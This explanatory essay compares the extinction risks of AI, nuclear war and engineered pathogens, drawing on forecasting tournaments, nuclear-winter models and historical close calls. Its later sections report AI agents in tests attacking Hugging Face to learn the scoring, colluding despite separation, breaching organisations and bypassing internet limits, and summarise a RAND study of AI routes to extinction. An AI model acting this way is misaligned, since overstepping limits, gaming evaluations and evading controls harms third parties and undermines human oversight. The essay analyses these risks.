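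The superforecasters' low figure for pathogens partly reflects doubts about who would use one. Many participants thought biological weapons were of little use to a government, because nobody can aim them and there are easier ways to kill people. Some replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological weapon as a deterrent, or that a small group might want to kill everybody. The estimates are much higher for a lower threshold. In Clancy's table, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and experts gave about 10%.

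The two thresholds can be combined by counting expected deaths among people now alive. On the superforecasters' medians, extinction accounts for about 30 million expected deaths from AI and 6 million from nuclear war. Adding the lesser catastrophes requires an assumption about how many people a typical one kills. If each kills a tenth of humanity, AI has the higher total, at about 44 million expected deaths to nuclear war's 37 million. If each kills a quarter, nuclear war has the higher total, at about 84 million to 65 million. The order changes at about 14%. So even someone who gives future generations no weight can't get a clear ranking of AI and nuclear war from these forecasts. The totals also leave out any lasting damage, which others have tried to estimate from the same medians.

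The experts' column needs more caution because no one person gave all three answers. AI experts estimated the danger from AI and nuclear experts the danger from nuclear weapons, so the order of the three numbers may only reflect which field attracts the most worried people. The experts' median estimates were about 1% for pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war, although Williams writes that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction.

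When the institute asked superforecasters and experts how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. It then asked them to allocate $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded relative to the size of the risk, although it deserved less in total than nuclear risk. The wording may also have mattered, since the $10,000 question asked specifically about existential risk.

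### From some nuclear war to the end of humanity

80,000 Hours collected all the estimates it could find, going back to 2000, of the chance of some kind of nuclear war. Its sources are the XPT, the company Good Judgment, the forecasting website Metaculus, Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of specialists, a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, and a 2021 study from the Applied Physics Laboratory.

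| Event | Source | Chance per year | Implied chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.54% | 33% |
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | XPT experts, 2022 | 0.61% | 37% |
| Nuclear attack | Lugar survey, 2005 | 2.21% | 81.5% |
| Nuclear war | Applied Physics Laboratory, 2021 | 1.00% | 53% |
| A state's nuclear detonation kills at least one person | Good Judgment, 2018 | 0.40% | 26% |
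| Nuclear detonation as an act of war | Metaculus, 2024 | 0.92% | 50% |
| Nuclear exchange | Metaculus, 2024 | 0.28% | 19% |
| Nuclear war kills at least a million people | 2008 survey | 0.39% | 26% |

In the table, a war that kills a million people has almost the same probability as a detonation that kills one, though the war can't be more likely. Different people made the two estimates, ten years apart, so no one contradicted themselves. The events in the table range from a single explosion to a large war, and the estimates differ as much because of who answered as because of what they were asked.

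To produce the last column, 80,000 Hours extended most of the forecasts from much shorter periods to 2100 by assuming that each year's chance is independent of the others. For example, the XPT figures come from a question about 2030, so no superforecaster in the tournament predicted a 33% chance by 2100. 80,000 Hours calls the assumption decent but imperfect, and notes that it may inflate the short-term forecasts.

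The inflation comes from uncertainty about the underlying risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual chance of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Treating the average, 1.05%, as a fixed rate gives a 55% chance of war over 75 years. Calculating the 75-year chance for each rate and averaging the results gives about 43%, because war would probably not happen in that time at the lower rate.

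Estimates of existential risk vary more. At the high end of the 80,000 Hours list, David Denkenberger's estimate of 0.3% a year implies a 20% chance by 2100. Vasco Grilo's estimate is the lowest, many orders of magnitude below the rest. 80,000 Hours considers the XPT medians the most informative but thinks forecasters generally overestimate nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities could cause. Its own estimate is about 0.01%, roughly a seventh of the superforecasters' median for extinction.

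That 0.01% is compatible with a 20–50% chance of some nuclear war because most of the wars covered by the larger estimate would leave nearly everyone alive. A single bomb that killed 1,001 people would meet the threshold in the XPT's question. The chance of a nuclear war that kills over a tenth of humanity is only 1 in 10, by 80,000 Hours' best guess. For the risk of existential catastrophe to be 0.01%, about one in a thousand of those wars would have to end in one.

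The guide considers the last step so unlikely partly because the arsenals are too small to kill everyone directly. An 800-kiloton warhead, a common size on Russian missiles, would kill almost everyone within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. The world has about 3.5 million square kilometres of urban land, so covering it would take 175,000 of these warheads. Only about 12,000 warheads of any size exist, and 45% of people live outside urban areas. Famine is the more serious threat to the survivors. But Luke Oman, who co-wrote one of the more pessimistic studies of nuclear winter, estimated in an interview that if a war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air, the chance of nobody surviving would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

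Oman's answer is very hard to reconcile with the XPT. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. That is roughly 200 times his upper figure, even though he was describing an extreme war. The superforecasters may have been thinking of much larger future arsenals. Forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 10% chance that the world will have more than 500,000 nuclear weapons by 2075, although only 19 people had answered. It seems at least as likely that the estimates differ because people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

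### How far to trust the numbers

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. Nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasts for 2100, and waiting until then will barely help show which estimates were better. If someone today thinks 3% and 0.38% are equally likely to be the correct risk of extinction from AI by 2100, humanity's survival to that year should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to about 49%.

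Reciprocal scoring, which grades participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts, was meant to provide a quicker test. The participants who did best at this also gave lower risks for every hazard. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), both below the 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. If people who are good at predicting opinion are also good at predicting events, the higher estimates look exaggerated. As a reason for doubt, Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

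The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for one of the three dangers (AI, biological risks and nuclear weapons) tended to give high estimates for the others. They may have a sensible reason, such as a low opinion of how well governments handle crises, or a belief that AI will help to cause wars and pandemics. But the correlation could also come from temperament, in which case some of the gap between 3% and 0.38% reflects differences in temperament between the groups. Temperament probably affects rankings less, because a gloomy person who doubles every estimate still has them in the same order. This is a reason to take the superforecasters' reversal more seriously than the absolute numbers.

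The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The institute recruited some of the experts through the EA Forum. Williams says the 14 biological-risk experts shouldn't be treated as representative of the profession. Eight were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, so the 1% figure for pathogens is the median of seven people's answers. Another commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

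On AI, the worry is nearly the opposite. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, wrote on LessWrong that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise in the tournament, though he saw only a small part of it. He said experts qualified by having some respectable publication about a catastrophic risk, which made them better informed than pundits but maybe not by much. The experts could therefore have been too worried about extinction in general and still have known too little about AI.

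The estimates also depend on how the answers are averaged. In the 80,000 Hours list, the nuclear experts' median for extinction is 0.55%, but the geometric mean of their odds, which gives more influence to very low answers, is 0.08%. For superforecasters the two figures are 0.07% and 0.03%. The experts therefore seem about eight times as worried as superforecasters by the median, but less than three times as worried by the geometric mean. Some forecasters answered zero, which would reduce a geometric mean to zero, so the EA Forum post *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* excludes those answers before calculating typical values.

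Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In the institute's separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of its employees, replying in a personal capacity, thought this had affected tournament participants much less, since experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That sounds right, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than most of the differences between hazards.

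Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and payments for persuading others. McCluskey blamed the format, which spread attention over 59 questions instead of focusing it on a few important disagreements. Other participants described hasty notes and week-long waits for replies. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after the period they could check, and more facts about the near future would not have brought them together.

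Alexander considered whether to defer to these numbers. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he admitted that the tournament removed most of his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts, such as bad incentives and ignorance of statistics. He also noted, half joking, that the participants hadn't deferred to one another. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, still several times higher than either group's. He didn't go lower because of McCluskey's description of the arguments, which included doubts about whether an AI could ever understand causality.

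The best defence of the XPT is that nothing better exists. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the two groups might both be wrong, but that their numbers let people explain where they start from and why they differ. Clancy, who worked for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, goes further and treats the forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the danger from engineered pathogens.

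Clancy studied whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm if it also makes such pathogens easier to create. He calculates that the experts' annual extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want to speed up science. The threshold is vastly higher on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but he can't tell from the XPT whether he is right to.

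### What has happened since 2022

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. One forecast about AI soon looked wrong. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but in 2023 Alexander cited a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The superforecasters also expected that an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, in about 2060, while the experts expected this in 2045. In 2023 Alexander thought GPT-4 was already very close to passing.

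On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and Alexander's article a year later. He guessed that a similar change would bring the superforecasters' figure to about 5%. That would rank AI above nuclear war, which they put at 4%, even for catastrophes that leave most people alive. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, they mostly kept their forecasts.

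They may have had a reason, since most superforecasters already expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, by 2100, and earlier arrival doesn't by itself show that it would kill anyone. After the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that cheap AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because fewer people answered.) For anyone who now thinks such AI is nearly certain to arrive by 2070, the relevant superforecaster estimate is therefore 1%, which makes AI well over ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Superforecasters and experts would still disagree, mostly about what happens after such systems exist.

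By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of what it counts as 172 questions in its existential risk tournament. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. This weakens the case for preferring the lower risk estimates just because superforecasters made them, but it doesn't confirm the higher ones. The early results are also a little unfair to sceptics, because a forecast of slow AI progress can be proved wrong within two years, decades before a forecast that AI may kill everyone this century could be.

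The institute studied nuclear war again in 2024, with Open Nuclear Network, a programme of Pax Sapiens. Open Nuclear Network's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024) describes the study as having the largest number of nuclear weapons policy experts ever to forecast the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. These experts put that chance at 5% by 2045, according to Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. Superforecasters gave a much lower figure, and the public gave one about twice the experts'. The study counted 10 million deaths as a catastrophe, one-eightieth of the XPT's threshold, so the 5% doesn't show that the experts were more worried than the XPT's superforecasters, who gave 4%.

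The nuclear study is more useful to a government than the XPT because it asked what would reduce the risk. Experts thought the risk would fall by a fifth if nuclear-armed states regularly reviewed their systems for ways an accidental launch could happen. Superforecasters thought it would fall by a tenth. If the experts are right about both the size of the reduction and the original 5% risk, the reviews would cut the chance of a catastrophe to 4% and save at least 100,000 lives in expectation. Participants attributed 26% of the risk to a conflict between Russia and NATO, more than to any other conflict. Few of them had worked in government or the armed forces, a serious gap in a study of decisions that presidents and generals would make.

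The institute has since set up panels of experts that it surveys repeatedly to track how opinions change, instead of relying on forecasts from a single summer. It has also studied how AI affects biological and cyber risks. It reports that superforecasters and specialists have so far tended to agree on those subjects, though they rarely agreed about extinction in 2022.

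## What models and past incidents show about each danger

The forecasters had very different evidence for each danger. Physicists and climate scientists have simulated nuclear war since the early 1980s. Pandemics have killed people throughout recorded history, though no known pandemic came from a pathogen that someone designed to kill. Most of the evidence of AI agents taking serious actions against their makers' wishes dates from 2026.

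### From warheads to famine

If the more pessimistic climate models are right, most of the people who died in a large nuclear war would starve, many of them in countries that were not bombed. Burning cities would send up black soot, which sunlight would heat and lift into the stratosphere. The soot could stay there for years because it would be above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. With less sunlight reaching the ground, the land would cool, rainfall would decrease and crops would fail.

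In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would go without food after a nuclear war. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. Five of the scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. The sixth and largest is a war of Russia against the United States and its allies, in which bombs also fall on China. Four of the six scenarios are enough to show the range.

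| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Cropland would cool by up to 1.5°C in the smallest nuclear war modelled and 14.8°C in the largest. During the last ice age, the world was about 5°C colder than it is now. Calories from the main crops would fall by 7% in the smallest war and around 90% in the largest.

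The figures in the last column rest on several assumptions and aren't a forecast of deaths. Xia and colleagues assume that every country stops exporting food, that people eat all the stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people. Each country then feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. They use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

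The end of trade would cause much of the hunger. In the smallest war, the world would have 13.5% more food calories for people than in 2010, because so much animal feed would go to humans instead. The 255 million would go hungry only because the food was in another country. By the same accounting, a halt to trade without a war would leave about 5% of people, roughly 350 million, without enough to eat.

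A war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could leave 2.5 billion people without food, but everyone could survive if all animal feed went to people, nobody wasted food at home and countries shared what they had equally. In the largest war, even these generous assumptions would leave people with an average of only about 1,100 calories a day. Xia and colleagues leave out some things that would help, such as greenhouses and hardier crops, and some that would make matters worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

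Even in the largest war in the paper, well over a billion people would still have enough to eat. Australia would do fairly well because its wheat might grow as well as before, or even better, in the cold, although many refugees would probably arrive. Such a war would far exceed the forecasters' 10% threshold for a catastrophe but would not come close to causing extinction.

### Does the soot rise high enough?

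These effects would occur only if the soot rose above the weather, and two groups of scientists disagree about whether it would. Both have studied a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, roughly the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues, mostly at universities, calculate that about 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere and cool the world for years.

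In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fireball, the fire and the smoke. Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, similar to the amount in earlier studies, but the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The cooling was much smaller than in earlier studies and was statistically significant only for the first five years.

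The Los Alamos team also put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into their climate model at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, and got about as much cooling as the earlier studies had. The two groups therefore more or less agree about how soot affects the climate, but disagree about the fires that produce it. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups' work, also traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows a bomb.

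Many small fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives smoke upwards in a column. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki did not. Robock and colleagues objected in 2019 that the simulated fire in the Los Alamos study had never become a firestorm. The Los Alamos team replied with new simulations that had enough fuel for a firestorm, and found that not much more soot rose.

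A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), using one model for the individual plumes and another for the global climate. According to a comment on the EA Forum post *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the Livermore group took no position on how likely firestorms were, but thought soot had a significant probability of rising high if they formed. The commenter also says Los Alamos found firestorms highly unlikely even with a lot of fuel, but this overlooks the later simulations.

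Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories generally doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because if the cooling after a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, the threat of one is less believable and the case for the weapons is weaker. He also complains that the laboratories, which have far more money, don't work with the civilian scientists.

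The other side has interests too. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have paid for research by Robock and Toon, and Ross grants that neither side has been politically neutral. But a scientist's funding is not evidence of how high smoke rises. Finding that out requires setting test fires and measuring the smoke, or at least running the competing models on the same fire.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which many people hoped would settle the matter, largely avoided saying which group was right. The US Congress had ordered the study, and the committee had access to classified work on fires and soot, but it did no modelling of its own and didn't estimate the results of any particular war. Its instructions also excluded radioactive fallout.

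The National Academies committee considers the understanding of the climate relatively robust, but says scientists know much less about how a war would be fought, how modern cities burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Each step adds to the uncertainty from the steps before it. The committee recommends that research groups run their models on identical inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

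The committee also proposed four war scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that countries would use about half their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. Its largest war therefore has less than half as many warheads as the war that Xia and colleagues estimate would leave 5.3 billion people without food. The famine wouldn't necessarily be half as bad, because the amount of soot depends heavily on how many of the targets are cities. The committee's uncertainty isn't evidence that the effects would be small, although people who already expect a mild outcome sometimes treat it that way.

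### One chance in 170 billion

Vasco Grilo, whose estimate was the lowest on the 80,000 Hours list, used figures from both sides of the soot dispute. He put the chance of nuclear war killing everyone at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² per year between 2025 and 2050, or about one in 170 billion.

He starts with a 1.31% chance per year that someone explodes a nuclear weapon as an act of war, based on a Metaculus forecast of 29% by 2050. He then simulates a million wars, randomly drawing the number of explosions, the share aimed at cities and the soot per kiloton for each. His two estimates of soot per kiloton differ by a factor of 68, so he uses a wide distribution that covers both. In 4.22% of the wars, the soot passes 84 million tonnes, the point at which he thinks the world could no longer grow enough food even if people shared it equally.

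For the last step, Grilo gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if there is too little food, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. The product is

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰.

He also has a far lower estimate, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, based on the death tolls of past wars. He combines the two using their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gives 5.93 × 10⁻¹².

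The risk estimate is so small because of the mammal figure and the averaging, and hardly at all because of what people know about nuclear war. The first two factors give a 0.055% chance per year, or about 1 in 1,800, of a war that leaves the world short of food, which most people would find alarming. The mammal figure then divides the risk by a million, and the averaging divides it by another 93.

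The mammal figure is the weakest part because it measures how often mammal species die out in an ordinary year, not in a year of nuclear famine. One commenter pointed out that the same reasoning gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in a year without any war, so the war would add no risk. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than a random mammal, and that a severe food shortage might reduce them to its level. That reply is coherent, but it makes the figure an analogy instead of a measurement. Replacing the figure with a 1 in 1,000 chance and dropping the estimate from past wars would raise the result more than 90,000-fold, to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

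The estimate from past wars depends even more on an assumption, because no war on record has come close to killing everyone. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity. To estimate the chance of a war 30 times worse, Grilo has to fit a curve to smaller wars and extend it to events larger than any in the data.

Estimates of the chance that a war will cause human extinction depend heavily on the curve used to model war deaths. If, in an invented example, the chance of a war exceeding a given size were inversely proportional to the square root of that size, a war that killed nearly everyone would be about 18% as likely as one at least as deadly as the Second World War. Another curve could match the known wars almost as well but drop steeply after the largest of them, making extinction practically impossible. Grilo considered 111 models and put the annual chance of extinction at 6.36 ×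 10⁻¹⁴. Another researcher, who used a single curve with a heavy tail, got about 0.01% a year, more than a billion times as high.

The choice of average also matters. Someone who thinks two estimates are equally likely to be right should take the ordinary average, which here is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 47 times Grilo's result. A second commenter argued more generally that if there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001%, the estimate has to be at least 0.0001%, however small the risk is in the other 90% of cases. Grilo accepted the principle but still expected his estimate to stay astronomically low. To keep his estimate at one in 170 billion, he has to be almost perfectly certain that he hasn't missed anything, and nobody should be that certain about a kind of war that has never happened.

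Grilo puts the yearly chance of extinction from AI at 0.001%, about 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war. He started with the same one-in-a-million rate for mammals and raised it tenfold based on judgement. Much of the gap comes from his method, because he divided the nuclear risk by a million after two other steps but applied none of these steps to the AI risk. His calculation supports the view that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone, but it can't establish that AI is a million times more likely to. It also leaves out how a war might affect the survivors' prospects.

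### Close calls and base rates

Nuclear weapons have nearly exploded by accident, and governments have nearly used them by mistake. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

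Warning systems have also produced false alarms. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack that turned out to be a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong, and he was right: sunlight on clouds had triggered it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

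Some people think these episodes show that the world has been lucky, while others think they show that the safeguards work. The absence of a nuclear war helps a little in deciding between these views. Suppose there have been ten serious close calls. If each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be about 60%, so the outcome would be unsurprising. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of avoiding war would be about 1 in 1,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that each crisis was about as likely as not to end in war, but it is compatible with a dangerously high risk, such as 5% per crisis.

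A simpler approach is to count years and ignore the close calls. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has happened in n trials. With no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives (s + ½)/(n + 1), which is 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year.

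Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior use the same data, but their annual estimates differ by a factor of two because they start from different assumptions about which rates were plausible before anyone looked at the record. If the uncertainty about the rate is carried forward, Laplace's rule gives about a 47% chance of a nuclear war by 2100 and the Jeffreys prior about 28%. Both treat 1962 and 1995 as equally dangerous years, which can't be right. Both also leave out the war of 1945, in which the United States used two nuclear weapons. With that year included, Laplace's rule gives 2.4% a year.

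Neither estimate indicates how large a nuclear war would be. The formulas only record whether a year had one, so one warhead fired at a ship and 2,000 fired at cities would each add one to s. Getting from 1.2% to a number of deaths requires an assumption about how often a first explosion leads to hundreds more, and 81 years without a nuclear explosion in war provide no evidence about that. The record is especially weak evidence about extinction, because no one would survive to record a war that killed everyone.

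### Pandemics, escapes and a trial with beginners

There is much more evidence about natural disease, and it shows that pandemics can be terrible without threatening the species. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in about five years. The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population, though estimates vary widely. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused around 15 million deaths in its first two years, or about 0.2% of the world's population. A pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza would kill more than 200 million people today, which is still well below the 10% threshold.

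Nature doesn't select pathogens for killing everyone. A disease that kills its hosts quickly often spreads less, and people differ in their resistance. Someone who designed a pathogen might try to get around these limits, so the history of natural plagues doesn't show whether a much worse artificial one is possible.

Laboratories have released dangerous pathogens several times. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that most researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, died of the disease. Anthrax from a Soviet military site killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004 and killed one person. Scientists and governments still dispute whether COVID-19 began in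 a laboratory.

Somewhat like the false alarms, these accidents make it hard to believe that careful people will never make a mistake. But they involved existing pathogens, so they are little help in estimating how many people a designed one would kill. Only the 1977 influenza spread worldwide, and it was fairly mild.

The new worry is that AI could give more people the skills to make a pathogen. Language models now beat experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants, so Hong and colleagues ran a larger randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assigned 153 beginners to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. They registered their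 plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results.

The models made no clear difference to the main outcome. About 5.2% of people with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times (a lower chance of success) to 2.6 times.

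The 5.2% and 6.6% correspond to just four and five people. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a doubling of the success rate, so the result is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more useful. The trial shows that a high score on a written test is a poor guide to what a beginner can do at a laboratory bench. Since the participants were beginners, it doesn't show what a trained biologist, who is more dangerous, could do with the same help.

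### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the study that Vermeer described in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, too spread out and too adaptable. The team considered nuclear war, pathogens and what The Sociable's summary of the study calls malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate.

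The team expected some people to survive a nuclear attack because even bombing all the most flammable places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs, and because there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. But the team thought a deliberate attack might kill an even larger share. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to find and kill in some other way.

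The team concluded that ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But far stronger greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them could make the whole planet too hot to live on. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change and nuclear war as unlikely routes to extinction, and pandemics as a bigger threat. This is a fair summary for ordinary warming, but it omits the stronger gases.

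In every case, the AI would need the goal of killing everyone, control over physical systems, human helpers or a way to hide its actions, and the ability to keep running once people were gone. Even so, the study could not rule out some routes to extinction, so its starting hypothesis did not fully hold, although headlines mostly presented the study as reassuring.

A search like this succeeds if it finds one good scenario, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. A failed search is more reassuring the more likely the searchers were to find a scenario if one existed. The nuclear result is strong because the number of warheads and the damage each can do are roughly known. Nobody can make a similar estimate for methods that haven't been identified. A successful search can also mislead, since a scenario that nobody can refute may still be extremely unlikely.

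### AI agents acting outside their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the computer-security skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and that the agents had been communicating although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

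Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests with faulty settings, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, one of its agents got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused most work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

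These incidents make some older reassurances about AI hard to defend. Agents have taken unauthorised actions in the real world, large numbers of them have worked together, and their makers didn't always notice at once. The agents were pursuing the narrow aims of a test, without instructions to cause harm, which is roughly how people who worry about AI have long expected trouble to start.

Breaking into a company is still far short of killing everyone or taking permanent control. The disclosures don't describe agents whose goal was to hurt people, and the companies were able to stop them. In some of the tests, the agents had also been told to hack, so one that attacked the wrong target had taken an assigned task too far. That is alarming in a security tool, but it is weaker evidence of hostility than an attack during an unrelated task would be.

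The AI incidents are harder to judge as close calls than the nuclear ones. Everyone understood what would have followed if Petrov had reported a real attack and his superiors had believed him, but nobody knows what the Hugging Face attack would have led to next, if anything. The incidents also can't provide a reliable yearly base rate, because Laplace's rule assumes that the chance stays about the same from year to year, while the number of agents and their abilities are changing within months. The public record also depends on what the companies noticed and chose to disclose, so a rise in reports could partly reflect more honesty.

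Researchers can measure how often an AI system exceeds its instructions in a controlled test. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards off completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model. These percentages apply to one artificial situation, but researchers can repeat the test and check them, which they can't do for most claims about AI catastrophe.

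The National Academies could break nuclear war into a series of steps, some of which scientists understand well and others badly. There is no agreed list of steps for an AI takeover. Researchers can test whether a model disobeys, but not yet whether a much more capable one would seek power, whether people could stop it, or how many would die if they couldn't. Some writers take this as a reason for calm, since a danger that nobody can model may not be real, and governments have measurable dangers to deal with. Others find it more worrying than anything in the nuclear models, because the world's 12,000 warheads limit the damage a nuclear war could do and they know of no such limit for AI.

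Neither reading follows from the lack of a model alone. Ignorance is a reason to give some weight to both very low and very high estimates, and people usually lean towards one end because of how capable they think AI will become. Those who expect it to stay a tool that people can switch off have good reason to put more weight on wars and pandemics, but if AI will outperform humans at nearly everything, as others expect, there isn't much comfort in no one having worked out how it would win.

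## Is extinction worse in kind? The argument and the objection

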